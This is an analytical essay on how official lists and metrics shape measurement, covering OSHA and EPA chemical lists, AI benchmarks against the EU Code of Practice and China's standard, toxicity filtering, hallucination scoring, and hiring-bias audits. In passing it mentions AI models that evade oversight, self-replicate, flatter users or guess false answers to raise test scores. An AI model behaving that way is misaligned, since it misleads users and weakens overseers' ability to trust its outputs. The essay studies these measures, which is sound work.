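In 2014, 95 per cent of OSHA's limits still dated from 1971, according to MHL News' *OSHA Outreach on Hazardous Substances* (2014). OSHA then had limits for about 470 substances, so well over 400 were that old. According to its website, OSHA has set new limits for only 16 agents since 1970. One of the old limits is for styrene, which is used to make fibreglass and can damage the nervous system. The legal limit was still 100 ppm in 2013, according to ChemDAQ's *OSHA uses General Duty Clause to Work Around Obsolete PELs* (2013). The 1989 rule had set it at 50 ppm,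 and the styrene industry agreed in 1996 to follow that limit voluntarily.

OSHA's output of standards had declined since the early 1980s under both parties, according to *OSHA Standards-Setting*, which Howard wrote in 2010 when he directed the government's institute for research on workplace health. Howard put less weight on the party in power than on requirements that Congress, presidents and courts had added over the years, such as small-business panels, cost-benefit analyses and a separate risk assessment for each substance. OSHA also slowed itself further by writing very long rules to survive lawsuits. From 2000 to 2008 it issued one health standard, and only because a court had ordered it to. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that OSHA's safety and health standards took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010, with a range from 15 months to 19 years.

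### One new air pollutant in 31 years

Congress wrote the second list itself, in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to set emission standards for the pollutants on it. The list had 189 entries, according to EPA's *Initial List of Hazardous Air Pollutants with Modifications*. Congress had included hydrogen sulfide by mistake and removed it in 1991, which shows that legislators could correct the list quickly when they wanted to. EPA removed four substances or groups of substances between 1996 and 2005 but added nothing until 2022.

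EPA can add a pollutant on its own initiative, and anyone can petition it to do so. The petitioner must show that the substance is an air pollutant that is known or can reasonably be expected to harm health or the environment. EPA then has 18 months to decide, and it may not refuse merely because it lacks staff or time. But the 18 months begin only once EPA decides that the petition is "complete."

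The one successful petition concerned 1-bromopropane, a solvent used to clean metal and electronics. EPA gave its history in the Federal Register (2022):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | The Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance petitions EPA |
| November 2011 | New York State's environment department also petitions |
| November 2012 | The Alliance supplies extra data at EPA's request |
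| February 2015 | EPA declares the petitions complete, and the 18 months begin |
| January 2017 | EPA publishes draft reasons for granting them |
| June 2020 | EPA grants them |
| January 2022 | EPA adds 1-bromopropane to the list |

The deadline did not start to run for more than four years, and EPA then missed it by almost four years. Part of the delay came from Albemarle, a manufacturer of the solvent, which asked for more time so that commenters could see new emissions data. EPA also spent part of the last 18 months deciding how its existing rules should treat a new entry on the list, a problem it had never faced before. E&E News reported a dispute over whether some emission standards would apply to the solvent immediately. EPA has no deadline for writing standards specifically for the solvent.

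ACGIH recommended a workplace limit of 0.1 ppm for 1-bromopropane in 2014, before EPA declared the petitions complete. OSHA still had no limit for it in 2018.

Companies were using 1-bromopropane in place of pollutants already on the list, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Expands the List of Clean Air Act Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2022). A fixed list can therefore push companies towards unlisted substances that may be no safer. The Alliance had a commercial reason to report the gap, presumably because it wanted the substitute to face the same rules as its members' own solvents. Victims of an unlisted hazard may not have a trade association to report it for them.

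### Quick to adopt, slow to change

| List | Adopting it | Changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace limits | About 425 at once, without hearings or comment | Evidence of risk and feasibility for each substance, often followed by a lawsuit |
| Air pollutants | 189 in one statute | A separate scientific case for each substance; 11 years for the only addition |

When officials have to change a list one entry at a time, the number of changes they can complete matters more than how often they review it. Suppose research gives good reason to change *r* entries a year and the agency can complete *c* changes. If *r* is larger than *c*, the backlog after *t* years is:

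(*r* − *c*)*t*

If research justified ten changes a year and OSHA kept to its early pace of 1.4 a year, it would be 172 changes behind after twenty years. An annual review would give a more accurate count of the overdue changes but would not make any of them. The 1989 rule was an attempt to increase OSHA's pace (*c*), and it failed because the court required nearly as much work for each of the 428 substances as a separate rule would have needed.

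The burden of proof also has advantages. It stops a regulator from imposing costs on an industry without good evidence. It also makes limits harder to weaken, because OSHA must follow the same procedure to revoke a standard. In 2001, EPA likewise refused a petition to take methanol off its list.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Most AI guidance is much easier to change than a chemical limit. NIST can rewrite its entry on confabulation without proving a significant risk or showing that every industry can afford the remedy. The drawback is that subjects can also be removed easily, and the Trump administration has instructed NIST to delete some from its framework. The EU amended even its binding AI Act within about two years of adopting it, though mainly to delay duties rather than to add new kinds of failure.

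Chemical limits are also unusually narrow. A limit for styrene can't cover 1-bromopropane, whereas a broad term like NIST's "valid and reliable" can cover new systems. But a narrow AI rule would probably go out of date faster than a chemical limit. Only knowledge about styrene has changed since 1971, while AI technology itself also changes.

The closest parallel would be a state law that ties a legal defence to NIST's July 2024 text, because NIST's later revisions, like ACGIH's, would not change the version in the law. A statutory ceiling on a benchmark score would carry more of this risk, because it would be both binding and numerical. The toxic-substance cases are good evidence about such rules, but weak evidence against voluntary lists in general.

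### What workers would have had without the list

If OSHA had needed full evidence for every limit from the start, most of the 425 substances would probably have had no limit for decades. The 1992 ruling, which left 164 substances with no federal limit, gives some idea of the effect.

For such substances OSHA can fall back on the "general duty" of every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Stille (2018), in *Enforcement Policy for Respiratory Hazards Not Covered by OSHA Permissible Exposure Limits*, sets out what an inspector must prove:

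1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its workers were exposed.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

A measurement above ACGIH's recommended value doesn't prove all this, and the third point is especially hard to prove for a disease like cancer, which takes years to develop. Without full proof, OSHA only sends a warning letter. Stille's sample letter concerns 1-bromopropane and recommends that the employer "voluntarily" reduce exposure. Where a legal limit exists, an inspector can rely on an air sample that exceeds it.

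Employers also pay attention to the legal limits. ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports that, in a survey of ISHN subscribers, 85 per cent of safety staff used OSHA's limits and 35 per cent used ACGIH's newer values. Safety data sheets have to show both figures, so many employers can see the stricter one without having to follow it. An old limit therefore matters a good deal to workers whose employers would otherwise do nothing.

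A legal limit can also make enforcement harder, though. Under Clark's guidance, when exposure was below the limit, inspectors who relied on the general duty had to prove that the employer specifically knew of the danger at that level. They did not have to prove this for a substance with no limit. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled on the case of a worker overcome by freon vapour at a concentration below the 1,000 ppm limit. It concluded that an employer may rely on a specific standard, according to ArentFox Schiff's *OSHA Circumvents Rulemaking by Implementing “Recommended” Air Contaminant Exposure Limits*.

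This protection for employers is incomplete. In 2013 OSHA fined a fibreglass factory $49,500, partly for styrene exposure that had injured workers' lungs at levels below the legal limit. But an outdated limit can make a general duty harder to enforce in the cases where the limit is wrong. The AI Act's presumption of conformity could have a similar effect if a harmonised standard contained an outdated test.

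## How an official list changes what developers measure

Critics of codification expect AI developers to treat official lists of failures much as many workplace safety staff treat OSHA's old exposure limits, by working to the official text even when something better is available. Their claim that lists distort measurement amounts to three predictions:

- Developers put more of their testing effort into the listed categories.
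- Scores in those categories improve without the underlying problem shrinking.
- Problems that are not on the list get less testing than before.

Whether an official list reduces testing for unlisted problems depends on the developer's testing budget. Suppose a developer spends 100 days on testing, 40 of them on risks that later appear on an official list, and the list then requires 70 days on those risks. Testing of everything else falls from 60 days to 30 if the budget stays at 100 days, but remains at 60 if the developer raises the budget to 130. Only figures from before and after a list appears can show which happened, and most of the available evidence is weaker.

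### What 194,955 test questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities named in the EU's Code of Practice. They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies had used. Only MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, appeared in the documents of all five companies. The researchers analysed five of the 23 benchmarks, along with Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts.

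The team used a language model to classify the 194,955 questions because there were too many to read by hand. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, using 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. The Code's final text lists one more of each, perhaps because the team worked from a draft. Three models then labelled the same sample, and the labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were closest to the experts'. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, often giving a question more than one label.

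| Benchmark | Questions | What it mainly asks for | Share with the hallucination label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Academic and professional knowledge | 77% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Answers free of stereotypes | 7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning | 83% |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Varied tasks that models once found difficult | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert knowledge | 74% |
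| TruthfulQA | 790 | Resistance to common misconceptions | 93% |

The six shares in the last column average 61.6 per cent, the study's best-known figure. Prandi and colleagues call it a share of the questions relevant to the Code, but it matches the share of all questions. The corresponding averages were 31.2 per cent for unreliable performance and 17.2 per cent for discriminatory bias. Few questions covered dangerous capabilities. Gemini found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, and none on collusion or conflict between AI systems.

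The zeros are believable, because an exam question about contract law can't show whether a model can copy itself. The high figure for hallucination is much less reliable. MMLU supplied 83 per cent of the questions with that label, because the classifier counted a factual question as a hallucination test if a wrong answer would be a false statement. Prandi and colleagues concede that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods, supplied only 738 of the questions labelled as hallucination tests.

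Some of the other labels look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. These are academic questions, so they seem unlikely to reveal harmful intentions. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from the exam.

The team also estimated how well the benchmarks cover the Code's four mandatory risks. They put harmful manipulation at 88.2 per cent, weapons at 1.7, cyber offence at 0.8 and loss of control at 0.4. But they counted hallucination and bias as part of manipulation, so even a chemistry question could count towards it. They also added up the labels, although one question could have several. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) reached nearly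 the opposite ranking, describing cybersecurity testing as quite mature and the evaluation of manipulation as being at an early stage.

### A gap that the law did not cause

*Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that developers can't meet the Code by citing a few famous benchmarks, but it is poor evidence that official lists distort measurement, because five of the six benchmarks were public by 2022 and the Code's first draft appeared in November 2024. Researchers wrote thousands of questions about facts and stereotypes because they saw problems with both in the models of the time.

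If anything, the result counts against the claim that an official list distorts what developers measure. Evading oversight, self-replication and automated AI research are all on the Code's list of capabilities, so if developers tested whatever officials named, the benchmarks should have had many questions about them. The study came out only a month after the Code's final text, which gave developers little time to respond, but it still describes officials asking for measurements that the popular benchmarks didn't provide.

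The choice of benchmarks also made the gap look larger. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding, which matter for hacking and for automated research. They excluded tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, though they recorded that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They also knew that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo. Prandi and colleagues argue that the public can't use evidence it never sees to hold a company to account. That is a fair point about disclosure, but a count of public questions doesn't show what developers measure in private.

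A better test of the distortion claim would repeat the count on developers' reports from before and after the Code, and compare the companies that signed it with Meta, which refused to sign. If signing redirected effort, the share of tests devoted to the four mandatory risks should have grown more among the signatories. The comparison would miss part of the law's influence, because the AI Act applies to Meta too.

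### China's standard sets the number of questions

The clearest case of a list dictating the test comes from China. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and names 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, and false and harmful information
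- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, age or region
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medical information, namely seriously inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user

An appendix describes how to test for them:

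| Set of questions | Minimum size | Minimum for each risk or topic | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks | The model refuses at least 95% |
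| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as Chinese history or gender | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The minimums for the main set add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, so the list fixes more than half of the smallest permitted test. The company can divide the other 870 among the risks as it chooses. The minimum for inaccurate content is only 20 questions, or 1 per cent of the set, whereas questions labelled hallucination dominated the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined.

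The pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one of them. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions were about gender discrimination and its model failed all of those but no others, it would score 97.5 per cent. If it failed every question on three such risks, it would probably still pass, with 92.5 per cent. A medical chatbot that got all 20 accuracy questions wrong and no others would score 99 per cent. The standard separately requires companies to take technical measures to improve accuracy, but sets no pass mark for the resulting accuracy.

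The appendices are formally "for reference", but the 90 per cent threshold and the 31 risks also appear in the main requirements, and the standard supports the official registration of services that can shape public opinion. A company that wants to register therefore has little reason to invent a different test. However, the introduction to CSET's translation questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition between Chinese developers.

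Companies are supposed to update the questions at least once a month, but the headings change more slowly. According to CSET, an earlier Chinese document already named more than 30 risks, and the drafters of the 2025 standard built on technical guidance from February 2024. Several groups of risks end with a catch-all such as "other types of discriminatory content", but no heading specifically covers an agent that takes an action nobody asked for.

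China's standard therefore supports the prediction that developers focus their testing on what an official list includes, at least in companies that follow the standard. It doesn't show whether Chinese models produce less harmful content as a result, or whether developers dropped other tests to make room for the listed ones.

### New tests built around the Code

European law has also begun to shape tests, though the known examples come from outside the large developers. *EU-Agent-Bench* uses EU legal norms to check whether an agent acts illegally when a user makes an innocent request. Mitchell (2026) reported in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* that Aithos, a non-profit, tested 12 models on ten scenarios based on the AI Act and data protection law, and that some broke the law in up to 93 per cent of cases. Both projects examine what agents do, which older benchmarks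 mostly ignored. Attention to an official text can evidently lead to newer kinds of test.

The Systemic Risk Index follows the Code most closely. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four mandatory risks and ran them on 18 models. The index has no heading for discrimination, which the Code's drafters decided to drop, so anyone who relied on the index alone would omit that risk too.

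Each item went through three stages. The team first asked the question in its published form. They then changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they placed the same request in a realistic working situation, with instructions, documents and an earlier conversation. A higher score means safer behaviour. The "average" combines the second and third stages, and the "worst case" takes the model's lowest score on each item in those stages:

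| Model | Published form | Reworded | Working situation | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 80 | 80 | 86 | 83 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 80 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |

These results are a partial test of the prediction that scores rise without the problem shrinking. If developers had trained their models to recognise the exact published questions, rewording should have lowered the scores a lot, but it changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points. The working situations changed scores much more, lowering them for 11 models and raising them for seven. GLM 5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash are almost level on the published questions but 21 points apart in the working situations. A regulator that wrote the published questions into a rule would treat the two models as equally safe.

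Emmerson and colleagues instead emphasize that scores fall by 14 to 37 points when they switch from the average to the worst case. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average. Suppose a model behaves safely 90 per cent of the time and the team asks each question in five ways. If the five outcomes are independent, the model is safe in all of them only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5), so ordinary inconsistency would lower its score by 31 points.

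The differences between models are more informative than the fall itself. Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same average to the nearest point, but Qwen is 13 points better in the worst case. A regulator should care more about the worst case for a risk such as help with a biological weapon, where one bad answer may be enough to cause harm. For a risk such as mildly biased wording, the average is arguably the better guide.

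A human judge checked 96 rewritten items and found that 83 per cent still tested the original harm, but only 67 per cent of those on manipulation did. People may read too much into the ratings. In a survey of 21 people who tried the index's website, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

### A toxicity score that stopped being useful

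Well before any of these official texts existed, researchers had seen what happens when developers optimise an indicator. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a DeepMind model less toxic, as measured by RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective API. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data, filtered the model's output with a second classifier, and steered the model away from toxic text during generation.

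By that measure, the treatment worked very well. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44 to 1 per cent with non-toxic prompts, and from 87 to 8 per cent with toxic ones. Human raters also found the treated models less toxic, so the problem had improved along with the score.

After the team applied the strongest methods, human raters considered most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30 per cent of the outputs that Perspective classified as toxic contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would have meant removing more harmless text of this kind.

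Filtering also did other harm. The strictest filter removed 78 per cent of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as one a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women actors than for text about men, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern and traces it to the classifiers' training data, in which minority dialects and identity words appear too often in text labelled "toxic".

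Perspective couldn't detect this damage, and its scores for the remaining toxicity were misleading. After filtering, it still found toxic continuations for more of the prompts in African American English (22 per cent) than in white-aligned English (14 per cent). Human raters found no clear difference between the two.

If a law had capped the figure for toxic prompts at 5 per cent, the developer of a model at 8 per cent would have had to keep filtering to comply, although most of the remaining alarms were false. Without such a law, Welbl and colleagues could conclude that the measure had reached its limits and recommend better ones. Taking away the freedom to stop using a flawed indicator is the most plausible way for codification to make it worse. But this case is hypothetical, and the actual damage in 2021 came from researchers' own choice of measure.

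### Exams that reward guessing

A benchmark can also encourage a failure that an official list names. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing answers partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero.

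Their remedy is to subtract points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Take two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance on the other 40. One admits what it doesn't know, and the other always guesses, getting 10 more right and 30 wrong:

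| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |

Under ordinary scoring, the model that produced 30 false answers scores ten points higher. The penalty for false answers needs to be set carefully. The paper's text gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model gains by guessing once it is more than two-thirds sure, so the same error in a standard would reward guesses below the intended 75% confidence.

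Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench (which tests software repairs) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with an invented detail.

The hallucination count in *Bench-2-CoP* is rather worrying because most of the questions with that label came from MMLU, an accuracy test on which guessing can raise the score. If an authority accepted a high MMLU score as evidence that a company had dealt with hallucination, it would reward guessing, and the company could satisfy the official category while making hallucination more common.

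Work by Kalai and colleagues suggests that adding a dedicated hallucination test to an official list would achieve little by itself. A model that admits ignorance would score better on that test but worse on nearly all the others, so they expect the other tests to outweigh it. They would rather change how the main benchmarks are scored. Officials who want fewer false answers might therefore do more good by asking how companies score their ordinary tests than by requiring a special one.

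### Tests that no list required

Developers and researchers also test for problems that no regulator requires them to measure. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, which cover toxicity and bias but also power-seeking and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Sycophancy has no separate entry among NIST's twelve risks or the Code's four mandatory ones, yet researchers wrote tests for it. This is modest evidence against the prediction that unlisted problems get neglected. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that the large developers ran these tests before every release and kept running them after the Code appeared.

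Companies' own safety frameworks also influenced the Code's four mandatory risks. Anthropic's framework, for example, includes safeguards to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. So the Code did not prompt all the testing that now falls under its headings, and the White House commitments of 2023 may have encouraged some of it.

The incentives could become stronger if benchmark results affected a company's legal position. Vanschoren proposes that the EU consider safety benchmarks alongside capabilities when it decides which models pose systemic risk. This would catch a model that is not among the most capable but is unusually willing to help with an attack. It would also give a developer whose model is near the threshold a reason to train it for the chosen benchmark. Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train on them, and AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from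 the industry consortium MLCommons, already mixes public and private prompts for this reason. But a developer would still know which categories counted and could neglect the rest.

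## Hiring audits and car tests: when a measure becomes the rule

Most official AI tests are too new to show what happens to a measure after companies have spent years working to meet it. Regulators and insurers have much longer experience with measures of hiring bias, crash protection and car emissions.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies have used the same rough test for hiring bias since 1978. It comes from *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. An official divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who are selected, by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the agencies generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8,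 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages one race, sex or ethnic group, whatever the employer intended.

Here is the rule applied to two imaginary employers:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 2,000 | 20 |
| Selected from the less successful group | 840 (42%) | 4 (20%) |
| Selected from the more successful group | 1,000 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
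| Ratio | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass | Fail |
| Gap in standard errors | 5.1 | 0.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. With selection rates *p* and *q* and *n* applicants in each group, it is:

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

For the large employer, this is 1.6 percentage points, and the actual gap is 8 points. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times, but the employer still passes.

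The small employer fails the four-fifths rule on very little evidence. If it had drawn ten of the 40 names at random, it would have picked five from each group only 28 per cent of the time. Any other split gives a ratio of 0.67 or lower, so a fair lottery would fail the rule 72 per cent of the time.

The same paragraph of the guidelines allows for both situations. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not be if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An official who remembers only the 0.8 threshold will misjudge both employers, a mistake that reading the whole paragraph could prevent.

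### From rule of thumb to software setting

Programmers mostly remembered the four-fifths threshold, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how it became a standard measure in fairness software. "Disparate impact" is the legal term for this kind of unintentional discrimination, and a court needs much more than a ratio to find it. Someone must choose the right population for comparison and an appropriate statistical test, and the employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. Watkins and colleagues write that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, which regulators with few resources use outside court.

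In 2015 a group of computer scientists published a definition under which a set of data "has disparate impact" if the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. The definition left out the legal defences and was not limited to employment. It also compared the minority with the majority, whereas the 1978 rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 40 per cent of the majority and 60 per cent of a minority, the 1978 rule gives a ratio of 0.67 for the majority and flags a problem, but the 2015 definition gives 1.5 and does not.

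Watkins and colleagues then looked at seven software toolkits and found that six suggested the 80 per cent threshold. Aequitas, one of the six, also applied it to other measures, such as the rate of false alarms. The documentation for another, Audit-AI, called the threshold a "legal requirement" and extended it beyond employment. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a Fairlearn user who had wanted one and used the 80 per cent figure from IBM's toolkit.

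The ratio also changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. Suppose a tool passes 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another. The ratio of pass rates is high, at 0.92, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. This hardly matters for a job with few openings, because nearly everyone is rejected. It could matter a lot for a fraud check or a bail decision, where a threshold carried over from hiring would not flag the disparity.

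No law made programmers adopt the number. Like the researchers who relied on Perspective API, they wanted a ready-made figure, and it helped that this one looked official.

### New York City makes the ratio compulsory

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made New York City the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

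Employers have much freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

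The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city can fine such an employer up to $1,500 a day, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that would cost the employer much more. If employers with bad results don't post them, the published ratios will look good even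 if no tool has become fairer.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger collection, covers 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53 per cent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier count of nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one that did. Real ratios are not independent, so this is only a rough check.

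Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, also found problems with the data behind the ratios:

- In 83 per cent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 per cent.
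- About 16 per cent of audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. At least one auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, which tells nobody anything about the tool.
- Employers may pool their data with other users of the same software, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants.

The required measure can also miss bias when everyone follows the rules. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same average, but the standard deviation is 10 points in one group and 8 in the other. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people above a cut-off that 5 per cent of the more varied group reaches, only 2 per cent of the other group reaches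 it, a ratio of 0.4. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, employers set their own cut-offs, so an audit at the median may not describe what happens to anyone's application.

The required audit does not cover age or disability. Yet the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved software that screened out older applicants.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the state comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department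 had found one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better inspections should produce more audits, but they would not make the median a better measure or supply the missing data.

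Local Law 144 is poor evidence that a compulsory measure makes companies improve their scores at the expense of everything else, because nobody can tell whether the scores improved. It is better evidence that companies choose what to disclose once a number can be used against them. A law that required developers to publish bias benchmarks could easily have the same problem.

### Forty-eight years at 0.8

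Researchers had proposed better methods long before New York acted. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, reviewed research advances on the four-fifths rule and significance testing that officials might consider in any revision of the guidelines. Officials never revised them, and the federal government now wants to abolish them for a different reason.

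On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, part of the argument is that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. An employer worried about its ratio might adjust whom it hired instead of fixing an unfair test. That incentive is real, but employers can also respond by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, which was the guidelines' purpose.

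After the opinion, the guidelines remained in the federal code and private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact, according to a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Agencies then began to act on the opinion. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC put repeal of the guidelines on its agenda, and by October it had sent a proposal to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

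Repeal would leave the 0.8 in the software toolkits, where no federal agency can delete it. It could also disrupt New York City's Local Law 144, which defines its racial and sex categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC on a form called the EEO-1. The EEOC plans to eliminate that report too, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). If it does, the city's law, read literally, would require audits by categories that no longer exist.

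### Crash protection on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. No law requires a good rating, but carmakers advertise them and buyers notice. In 2012 the institute added a "small overlap" test, which resembles a collision with a tree or pole. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The main beams that absorb energy in a wider frontal crash are mostly further in, so many cars that did well in the older test did badly in this one. When the institute tested 13 small SUVs in 2013, only two earned either of its top two ratings.

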